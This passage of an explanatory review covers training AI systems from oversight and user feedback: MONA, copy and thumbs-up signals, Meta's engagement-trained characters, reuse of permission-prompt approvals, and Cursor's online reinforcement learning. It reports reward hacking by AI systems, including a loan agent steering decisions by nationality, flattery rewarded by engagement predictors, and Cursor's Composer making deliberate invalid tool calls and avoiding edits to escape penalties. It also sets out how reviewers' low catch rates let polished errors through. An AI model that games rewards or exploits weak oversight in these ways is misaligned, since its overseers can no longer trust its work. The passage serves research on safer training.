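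In this third experiment, the researchers computed the approval from an agent that already did the task correctly, so it nearly revealed the right actions. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed credit for more future steps to do well, and crediting more steps made the hack more likely. With no approval at all, the agent also needed credit for more steps, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval. This supports Christiano's view that an indifferent overseer produces a poor agent rather than a dangerous one, but it also suggests that an erratic overseer may be worse than none.

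Language models scored the tests and the loan summaries, and no person supplied the approval in any of these experiments. The results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but they do not show how well human overseers would guide an agent.

Farquhar and colleagues also report an inconclusive test with two agents bidding in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and one even signalled its spending limit through the size of its opening bid. But they settled on honest bidding under both ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents this hack.

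Independent work on MONA is scarce. Heath replaced the computed approval in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained on examples. In his best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Most runs used a single random seed and had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. One of his classifiers was also trained to recognise the hack, whereas MONA is meant for overseers who can't. The 91.5 and 0 percent figures aren't a replication, because he read them from the published data and didn't repeat the original training.

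### Judging in advance or from the result

If an overseer waits to see a step's results before approving it, the approval again rewards the agent for what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan task by having a separate, fixed model make the decision from each summary and using its score as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered that model's decisions according to the applicant's nationality, even though training never gave the agent credit for its own later decision.

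They describe six ways to arrive at an approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the overseer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help her finish the task herself | She rejects good steps that she couldn't build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | She misjudges a step that looks promising |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a reward from a hack and doesn't mention the hack |
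| Finishes the task herself and scores the result | The agent's step nudges her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and scores the result | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. It requires the overseer to judge plans, as Claude Code users do when they approve one.

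Waiting for results has advantages. If an assistant failed to book a flight and the user didn't notice, the user would rate it differently after finding no ticket. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers simulated outcomes of a model's actions. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge actions in advance and address sycophancy by other means, because feedback from outcomes can encourage multi-step hacks.

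Whether it is safer to reward approved steps or good results depends on whether the agent can influence how people measure the results. If a company counts payments in a bank account that the agent can't access, rewarding results is fairly safe, though the agent could still raise the total by charging customers twice. If the agent writes the log or the tests used to measure its results, there is a much stronger case for judging its steps in advance.

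### Objections and replies

**The overseer's foresight limits the agent.** In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that top players first thought was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They consider the loss worthwhile for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. For 2025 systems, they advised against MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

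The MONA paper also proves that MONA can match or outperform an expert if the approval for each step equals the reward the expert would go on to collect after it. If the expert is the best possible player, MONA finds the best strategy. Both proofs assume that someone can estimate those future rewards exactly. If the rewards are flawed, an exact estimate also includes whatever a hack would earn, and MONA would learn the hack. MONA's protection therefore comes from overseers not foreseeing, or not endorsing, what the hack would earn, and the same limited foresight keeps MONA from learning AlphaGo's move.

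**An agent can still deceive in one step.** In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Sycophancy also fits into a single reply, so MONA does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent, provided that designers keep steps small enough to evaluate. Judging the step itself can help, since an overseer who sees `2>/dev/null` in an installation command, and knows that it discards error messages, can tell that the log may be missing errors. Smaller steps require more judgments, but an overseer can spend far longer on each one during training than a user can at a permission prompt.

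**An agent can learn to make steps look promising.** If overseers share a weakness for confident explanations, MONA will reward them, just as RLHF does. Letting the agent explain its steps can help an overseer recognise a good idea, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make single-step hacking more likely. A defender can answer that each mistaken approval earns the agent only one reward. If the overseer approves opening the wrong page on a restaurant's website, she can see the mistake at the next step and reward the agent for going back, but she can't undo a step that leaks a password.

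**Short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted model.** Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who warned in 2020 that a model can learn to plan for itself under any training method. They agree that MONA removes an incentive for such planning but does not guarantee that a model won't do it. A model that had acquired a goal elsewhere in its training could still choose a harmless-looking step because it makes a later hack possible. Training would not reward this planning, but an overseer who saw nothing wrong with the step would not discourage it either.

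## What can be learned from behaviour that was not meant as feedback?

An overseer who judges an agent's steps has to think about each one. Passive signals, such as copying an answer or saying thanks, require no extra time from anyone, and a popular product collects millions of them. A developer can learn from them only by working out how each kind of signal relates to the quality of the answer.

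### Why a missing copy isn't a complaint

The formula of Wang and colleagues implies that a user who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied with it. The share of satisfied users who don't copy also varies between answers, so raw copy counts can rank answers wrongly.

Suppose a developer asks a chatbot why her checkout rejects some cards. Answer A is a code snippet that works around the fault, and answer B explains the cause in words. A satisfies 60 percent of the users who see it, and 30 percent of the satisfied users copy it. B satisfies 80 percent, but only 10 percent of the satisfied users copy it, because they don't need to copy an explanation to use it.

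| Per 1,000 users | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 800 |
| Copied the answer | 180 | 80 |
| Didn't copy it | 820 | 920 |
| Satisfied users among those who didn't copy | 420 (51%) | 720 (78%) |

Raw copies favour A by 18 percent to 8. A reward model trained on them would learn to prefer snippets, although more people were happy with the explanation. Dividing by the copying rates restores the true order:

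satisfied with A = 0.18 / 0.30 = 60 percent

satisfied with B = 0.08 / 0.10 = 80 percent

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Each copy of B stands for ten satisfied users, and each copy of A for a little over three.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of how often satisfied users copy, and a company's logs don't contain those rates. In the logs, 8 percent of all users copied B, so the rate among satisfied users could be anywhere from 8 percent (if everyone liked B) to 100 percent (if only 8 percent did). B stays ahead of A only if the company estimates B's rate at less than 13.3 percent. An estimate of 15 percent would put satisfaction with B at 53 percent and make A look better again.

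To measure the rate, the company would have to ask some users whether they were satisfied. But if it asks a random sample about B, it learns directly how many people like B and no longer needs the copies. The copies are useful only if the measured rate also holds for answers that the company never asked about. That assumption is risky because the rate may depend on the type of request, the length of the answer and even the position of the copy button.

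Wang and colleagues propose estimating both quantities from the text of each request and answer. If s is the estimated chance that a user likes an answer and t the chance that she acts if she does, then:

chance that a user who didn't copy was satisfied = s × (1 − t) / (1 − s × t)

For B this gives 0.72 / 0.92, or 78 percent, as in the table. During training, the method counts each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked in these proportions, then updates its estimates of s and t and repeats.

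They prove that this is right on average if the estimated proportions are the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the frequency of copying depends only on s × t. If 60 percent of users like an answer and 30 percent of those copy it, 18 percent of users copy it, the same as if 30 percent like it and 60 percent of those copy it. Telling these cases apart requires information other than the copies.

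In experiments, the method did much better than treating every uncopied answer as disliked. Its reward model explained 79 percent of the variation in the true labels on a dataset of safety ratings, compared with 55 percent for the simpler approach, and 31 percent on a dataset of helpfulness ratings, compared with 12. Wang and colleagues had simulated the copies from people's explicit ratings, which let them check the results. But in the simulation, the chance that an answer was copied depended on whether it was good, not on the kind of request, so the experiments don't show that the method would rank a snippet and an explanation correctly.

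### Clicks as comparisons, and clicks people regret

Interpreting behaviour that was not meant as feedback was a problem for search engines long before chatbots. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they looked through Google results. They found that people tended to click results near the top partly because they trusted the ranking, so a click was a poor absolute measure of relevance. Clicks were more useful for comparing results, since someone who looks past the first result and clicks the third probably prefers the third.

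Comparing two options that the same person has considered reduces the effect of how readily she clicks in general. Chatbots usually show one answer at a time, so the user has no other answer to pass over. The nearest equivalent is when a user asks for a second answer and copies it instead of the first. Even this comparison would favour a snippet over an explanation, because snippets are more likely to be copied, whoever the user is.

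In a 2022 model by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, a person has an impulsive side and a reflective side, whose preferences can conflict. A platform that measures only how much she consumes can't tell whether she continues because the content is worthwhile or because it is hard to stop. If it supplies more of whatever keeps her there, her use can rise while she becomes worse off by her own standards.

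Correcting for copying rates cannot show whether people are later glad of what they did. Suppose someone means to spend ten minutes with a companion chatbot and stays for ninety. A perfect correction of the usage data would show how much she wanted to continue at the time, but not whether she was glad the next morning. This argument is theoretical, and its importance surely depends on the product, since people rarely regret copying a working snippet of code.

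### Engagement signals at Meta

Meta has tried to learn from such behaviour in a product meant to keep people talking. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply and whether the user would give the reply a thumbs-up. In a small study, both predictions ranked successive versions much as a reward model trained on annotators' preferences did.

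Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged the predictions unfit for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning, because they found four biases that a chatbot could exploit:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good-nights are common, so the predictor rewards flattery, much as in the GPT-4o episode.
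- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can do well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

In each case, something other than the quality of the reply changes the chance of a reaction, as the format did with the snippet and the explanation. Comparing replies to the same message removes some of this problem, since all the candidates have the same history, but a long or flattering reply can still score higher.

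Nie and colleagues gave the predictions a smaller role. A model wrote several candidate replies to each user message, and the highest-scoring reply entered the training data if it passed a threshold. The main score came from the preferences of trained annotators, while predicted thumbs-up and continuation supplied extra scores.

Ranking limits the damage a bad score can do. If a model ends 1 percent of its replies with a flattering goodbye, choosing the best of eight replies can raise that share to at most about 8 percent, whereas reinforcement learning can keep raising it for as long as the score rises. But the limit applies to only one round, and Meta rebuilt its training set for each new version, so a bias could still grow over time.

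The twelfth version showed that optimising too hard can make a chatbot worse, even when annotators' preferences are the main reward. A reward model preferred its replies to user traffic over its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 percent. People who used the characters also used them 2.9 percent less. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model, and they now aim to keep such win rates near 60 percent and always below 65. One failed version is weak evidence for such an exact threshold, but a widening gap between two reward models is a sensible warning sign.

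Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The best results were an 8.8 percent rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4 percent rise in how much they used them. This is strong evidence that the process achieved what Meta wanted. But engagement was both the goal and the measure of success, so a user who talked for longer than she would have liked counted as a success. The tests were also too short to pick up many of the regrets users might have had later.

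### Complaints in chat logs

Users also react in words, which can convey more than a click. Someone who writes "No, I said size 9" mainly wants a better answer, but she also identifies the mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, it appeared in more than half of users' later messages and was mostly negative. Praise was rare, and some of it came from users who had got round a model's safeguards and received help with a harmful request. Training on praised answers would therefore reward the model for complying with such requests.

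Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint. For one set of answers they gave it the request and the complaint, and for the other only the request. They then trained two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests. Higher scores are better on both.

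| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench: Mistral-7B | WildBench: Vicuna-7B | WildBench: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

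Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint made the trained models better on short questions and worse on complex ones. Random requests produced most of the gain, so much of it, especially for Mistral, came from imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

The result may also depend on what the grader is given. In the LMSYS data, a reward model given only the original request rated the complaint-based answer above the fresh one 19 percent of the time. When it was also given the complaint, it did so 48 percent of the time.

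In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is valuable and that automatic graders miss the improvement it brings. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions and had another model plant errors in them. In one example, the error removes the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback explaining the correction.

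The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86 percent of the errors without feedback and 96 percent with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, fixed less than half without feedback and about 80 percent with it. Telling the models only that something was wrong still helped both a little.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two revisions without showing it the feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that revision 81 percent of the time for the smaller model's work but only 55 percent for the larger model's. In real conversations, the figures were 54 and 34 percent. A declared tie counted as a wrong answer, so 34 percent isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but a judge with that accuracy is a poor basis for deciding whether feedback works.

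The proposed explanation is convincing. A model that can't find an error by itself is also likely to miss that someone else has corrected it. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it chose the corrected answer 88 percent of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72 percent for those it could fix only with feedback. A model is therefore worst at recognising the value of the complaints that a similar model would learn most from.

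The evidence from planted errors is strong, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew the right correction and their automatic check agreed well with a human annotator. The evidence from real conversations is much weaker, because a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's complaint. This favours a model that has read the complaint, even if the user was mistaken. The automatic check also agreed poorly with the annotator, with a kappa of 0.24. Many complaints don't apply to other users. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is requesting a change that not everyone would want. A filtering model classed only 48 percent of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

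Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the revisions, so they haven't shown that Liu and colleagues' poor WildBench results came from the grader. An experiment could settle this by training a model on complaint-based answers and testing it on problems with known solutions, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. So far, there is a stronger case for using a complaint to repair the answer in the same conversation than for training on it.

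### When polite users teach a model to fail

A few misread reactions may do little harm among millions, but they matter far more when a model on someone's phone learns from one person and each night's training affects the next day's work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this in 127 "lives", each following one small language model for up to a year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device.

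In most of the experiments, a model attempted 30 purchases a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the program trained the model on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. Exams on 50 unseen shopping requests measured progress on a scale from 0 to 100, and an untrained model scored about 13.

Kongsilp compared several ways to judge the model's work, including the shop's own score, which a real product wouldn't have, and the model's rating of its own work. Another was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction and stayed the same throughout. Kongsilp built three versions of this separate model and tested the later two on users who could be polite, vague or indirect.

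| Judge | Simulated users | Average score on day 14 | Individual lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's score | Both kinds | 62–63 | All close together |
| The model itself | Plain-spoken | 27 | All lower than on day 7, when they averaged 55 |
| Reaction reader, version 1 | Plain-spoken | 40 | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Reaction reader, version 2 | Often polite or vague | 23 | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
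| Reaction reader, version 3 | Often polite or vague | 45 | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

In each of the three lives that collapsed under version 2, the model learned on the first night from one to three polite reactions to failure. In one case, a user wanted loafers and the model bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score with 92 percent confidence, so the program trained the model to repeat the failed attempt. The model failed more often the next day, and users' polite reactions led the program to train it on more failed attempts. In these lives, failed attempts made up at least 96 percent of what the model learned from.

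The best evidence that bad lessons caused the collapse comes from the first night, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives in which a reaction reader was the judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0–3. None of the other 13 ended that low. Kongsilp also reports a correlation of −0.81, across 97 lives, between the share of failures among the lessons and the score on day 14, but this is partly circular because a model that has stopped succeeding can only produce failures to learn from.

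The models were learning a very simple skill, completing a purchase. Untrained models bought something in only 19 percent of exam tasks, while those trained on the shop's score did so in 99 percent. The quality of what they bought hardly changed. When a model collapsed, it stopped completing purchases. A few bad lessons may do less damage to a more complex skill, or to a larger model.

Version 3 of the reader first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It treats thanks for trying, sarcasm, grudging acceptance and silence as unclear, and the model learns nothing from them. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success from 15.8 to 1.0 percent. It also lowered the share of genuine acceptances that the reader recognised from 70 to 59 percent, so a higher h came with a higher f.

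The lessons became cleaner but scarcer. The four surviving lives learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 under the shop's score. By day 60 all four lives had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why, and suggests limiting a model judged by the shop's score to two lessons a day to see whether it declines too.

### When the user can't see the result

The shoppers in WebShop always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the customer sees the conversation but not the database where the agent makes or cancels bookings. Version 3 correctly took these customers' thanks as sincere, but 80 percent of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked an agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it hadn't completed the task.

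The 1.7-billion-parameter models that learned from these reactions completed 23 percent of exam tasks at the start and 4 percent after 30 days. Misplaced thanks can't explain the whole fall, because models trained on the true outcome also fell, from 23 to 13 percent. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, and they got worse at other work. The two groups differed most on airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes ended at 35 percent and those trained on reactions at 2 percent. Each group had only three lives.

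Conversations recorded before any training show that thanks can be misleading. In the airline tasks, the reader accepted 30 percent of failures and only 6 percent of successes. By Bayes' rule, acceptance therefore multiplied the odds of failure by five (0.30 / 0.06). In the retail tasks, it accepted 6 percent of failures and 50 percent of successes, so acceptance cut the odds of failure to about an eighth. These ratios are rough, because the reader accepted only 34 conversations. The two sets of tasks probably differ because some airline requests should be refused, and a customer who gets a refund that the rules forbid will leave happier than one who is rightly turned down.

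All of these users were simulated, and real people may be more or less polite. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop users, and the instructions for building version 3 included an example almost identical to the reaction that version 2 had misinterpreted, so those users don't provide an independent test of version 3's improvement. The τ²-bench result depends less on how the simulation imitates manners, because however well a program interprets a customer's thanks, it can't learn from them something the customer never knew.

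### Deliberate and passive signals compared

| | Deliberate feedback | Passive signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People's time, and often a rater's wages | No extra effort for the user, but hard to interpret |
| Coverage | Usually a small share of outputs | Potentially every interaction, though many leave no clear sign |
| Selection | A company can choose at random what raters judge; users who volunteer ratings select themselves | Depends on the type of answer, the point in the conversation and the user's habits |
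| What the person knew | A company can supply evidence and time to check it, but often doesn't | Whatever the user happened to notice; a later action may reflect the result |
| Ease of gaming | Persuasion, flattery and hidden errors | The same, plus anything that prompts the action without improving the answer |

The greatest advantage of passive signals is their quantity, but more data doesn't remove a bias. With ten million users, a company would know almost exactly that people copy answer A 18 percent of the time and answer B 8 percent, and it would still wrongly rank A above B. If it asked 200 randomly chosen users about each answer and they all replied honestly, it would find B ahead by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points.

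Deliberate judgments are noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of chatbot replies. On labels from a single annotator, their trained reward models did barely better than an untrained one. The improvement became clear only on pairs where all three annotators agreed. A company can reduce random disagreement by asking more people, but recording more instances of copying won't correct a difference in copying rates.

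Passive signals can be better evidence than approval when they come later. A rater may approve a shoe purchase before anyone has worn the shoes, while a customer who returns them has learned that they don't fit. Kongsilp suggests that models could learn from returns, edits, cancellations and repeated requests, since people don't return a product to be polite. But many dissatisfied customers never return anything, so the company would still have to estimate how often dissatisfaction leads to a return.

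Training can also make a correction out of date. Suppose a company measures B's copying rate at 10 percent and trains a chatbot on the corrected figures. The chatbot starts putting explanations in a box with a prominent copy button, and the rate rises to 12 percent while satisfaction stays at 80 percent. Users now copy 9.6 percent of the explanations (12 percent of 80 percent). Dividing by the old rate gives 96 percent satisfaction, so the company would record a large improvement although satisfaction had not changed.

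## Can approvals collected for oversight be reused as training labels?

A company that runs a coding agent collects many Yes or No answers from users at permission prompts, and training on them would cost almost nothing. But these answers record whether a user allowed a command to run, while a training label should record whether running it was a good idea.

Approvals collected for oversight can be misleading as training labels, because people don't approve or refuse a command only on how useful it is. A developer will approve a command that lists the same folder for the fourth time, since it does no harm, but she may refuse a sound database change because she wants a colleague to be awake when it runs. A model trained to get her approval would learn to prefer the pointless command. Some other commands run under a saved rule without being shown to her, and a log that marks these as approved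 includes approvals that nobody gave.

### Refused actions have no outcome

If the developer approves a command, the company can later check what it did, but if she refuses, the command never runs and nobody learns whether she was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a lender who must make a loan to find out whether the applicant would repay it.

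Training only on accepted cases can produce a badly wrong model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. In terms of loans, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model rejects the 90% who belong to one group. The model has a single adjustable number and treats the two groups as opposites, so evidence that one group repays lowers its prediction for the other. The lender sees repayments only from the smaller group, and after one round of retraining on them, the model predicts that the larger group won't repay, with as much confidence as its settings allow. Real models are more flexible, so this is a worst case.

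A common fix is to give extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here. For instance, if users refuse every command of some kind, there are no approved commands of that kind to weight.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume the worst about each refused case, within the range known to be possible. The possible error grows with the share of refused cases and the width of that range. Claude Code users refuse only 3 percent of permission prompts, so even if nothing is known about the refused commands, the overall share of bad commands is uncertain by just 3 percentage points. That precision would be excellent for a lender, but it is far too coarse to estimate the share of dangerous commands if that share is one in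 1,000.

Careless reviewers leave more outcomes to examine. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's planted-command test, 86 percent of dangerous commands would run, compared with 20 percent under a reviewer who catches 80 percent. A company with careless reviewers can learn more from what the commands did than from the reviewers' decisions.

Differences between reviewers can also help fill in the missing outcomes of refused cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines when those outcomes can be inferred from similar cases that another person accepted. This would work for permission prompts if cautious and relaxed users faced similar commands, but the cautious users may be working on production servers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes.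 In simulations, this combined approach did best in every case except its known failure mode. Agreement between users is weaker evidence at a permission prompt, because two people who press Yes by reflex will agree about nearly everything.

### The feedback loop

Reusing approvals could also make oversight worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent proposals and training then produces more of them. They expect this to lead to confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of approvals even less informative.

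They call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch less as prompts accumulate | Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early and 5% after 50 prompts, but these were different people |
| Tired reviewers favour fluent proposals | Indirect: written rationales made competition evaluators rely more on AI, but that study didn't test the effect of tiredness |
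| Companies train on approvals | Cursor documents this for code suggestions; its accounts don't mention permission prompts |
| Training on approval produces errors that people miss | In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the catch rate fell from 70% to 52% |
| Harder review spoils the next round of labels, and so on | Conjecture; Mitchell and colleagues report no test of it |

The last step would make the process a loop. Without it, training on approvals might lower the catch rate once and do no further damage. To test this step, researchers could train a model on approvals, give its work to the same reviewers, train again on their new answers, and measure h after each round.

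There is also a theoretical reason to expect less trouble. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with a grader that makes mistakes. If an approval earns a reward, a good action earns it with probability 1 − f and a bad one with probability 1 − h. The difference decides the direction of training:

J = (1 − f) − (1 − h) = h − f

When J is positive, the model improves and grading mistakes only slow it down, but when J is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model to write Python with artificial grading errors. On this account even very poor reviewers are useful, because the training time needed grows roughly as 1/J. A model trained on approvals from reviewers with an h of 0.136 and an f of 0.03 would need about nine times as many training steps as one trained on approvals from perfect reviewers.

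The calculation treats all bad actions alike, though. Reviewers may catch most clumsy errors, which keeps J positive, but approve 98 percent of polished errors and only 95 percent of good proposals. Once training has removed the clumsy errors, it will then favour polished errors over good work. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift as the model and the grader change together, in which case J gives only the direction of training at that moment.

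### Correcting the labels

If a company knows h and f, it can correct for its reviewers' mistakes. The refusal rate combines correct and mistaken refusals, so rearranging the formula for it gives an unbiased estimate of the share of bad items:

estimated share of bad items = (refusal rate − f) / (h − f)

Dividing by h − f magnifies chance variation when h − f is small, because the variance of the estimate is the variance of the refusal rate multiplied by 1/(h − f)². The table applies this to two illustrative sets of reviewers, assuming 1 percent of commands are bad. For the first set, h comes from Anthropic's test and f is a guess. For the second, both values are invented.

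| | h = 0.136, f = 0.03 | h = 0.8, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance multiplied by | 89 | 1.8 |
| Margin of error with 10,000 clicks | 3.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Clicks needed for a margin of half a point | about 410,000 | about 15,000 |

A popular product could collect 410,000 clicks quickly, but more clicks don't correct a small error in f. If the first group's true f is 3.1 percent instead of 3, the estimated share of bad commands rises from 1 to 1.9 percent. If it is 2.9 percent, the estimate drops to 0.07 percent. The guess of 3 percent also comes from the refusal rate in real use, and putting that same rate into the formula gives an estimate of zero dangerous commands, whatever the true share is. The company has to measure f separately, on commands it knows to be good.

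Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the same correction to individual rewards. In the notation used here:

value of an approval = h / (h − f)

value of a refusal = −(1 − h) / (h − f)

Good actions then score 1 on average and bad ones 0, as they would with perfect labels. For the careless reviewers, an approval counts as 1.3 and a refusal as −8.2. One refusal outweighs six approvals, so a few users who refuse good commands for unrelated reasons could easily disrupt training. Cai and colleagues also propose a second correction that avoids the division and needs only f.

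Both corrections assume that mistakes don't depend on what the model wrote. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption on maths problems by simulating a checker that wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered the model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent. Uneven mistakes can therefore make a model worse, rather than only slowing its training, even when h is above f for every format.

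However, the checker accepted wrong answers at the same 20 percent rate in every format, so the model couldn't improve its chances of approval by switching formats. With human reviewers it may be able to, for example by adding a fluent explanation.

Suppose a company measures h, the share of bad commands that reviewers refuse, at 0.8 and f, the share of good commands they refuse, at 0.05. If 10 percent of its agent's commands are bad, the refusal rate is 12.5 percent, and the formula correctly gives 10 percent. Training then moves the agent towards errors that reviewers catch only 30 percent of the time. The refusal rate falls to 7.5 percent, and the formula gives 3.3 percent, although 10 percent of commands are still bad. The corrected rewards are also wrong, because each bad command now receives 0.67 on average instead of 0. If the catch rate falls to 5 percent, bad commands receive the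 same average reward as good ones, and the formula gives zero.

The company can update the correction by remeasuring h on its current model's errors, but it must first find those errors without relying on the clicks.

### Training on accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has trained models on its users' decisions in production. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average:

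0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor collected new data and released an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if opportunities to suggest were equally common, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the gain was mostly fewer unwanted interruptions.

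These labels suit their purpose better than permission clicks do. The user sees the whole suggestion, and the model has to predict whether she will use it, which is what the label records. Cursor can also let the model try varied suggestions to learn which ones people want, because a bad one distracts the user only for a moment, whereas an agent can't safely try dangerous commands.

A rejection can still be unclear. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The system would record a good suggestion as rejected if a developer was still reading it when the time ran out.

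Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In comparisons between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The gains were modest, but whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure of its quality than whether someone accepted it.

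Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer began making invalid calls deliberately, since discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward.

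Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in production, because real users want their work done and will object. That is reasonable for broken calls and needless questions, which users can see. But users may keep a faulty edit that looks right and not complain. A drop in complaints could therefore mean that the code has improved or that its faults have become harder to notice.

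GitHub, the code-hosting company, trained a similar feature in its Copilot assistant differently. It first used pull requests, which are changes programmers submit for review. These showed finished code but not the edits that led to it, and they included almost no cases where the code should have been left alone. The model did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions and later added a reasoning model as a grader. This is a warning about reuse, because records kept for reviewing code were poor examples of how to edit it.

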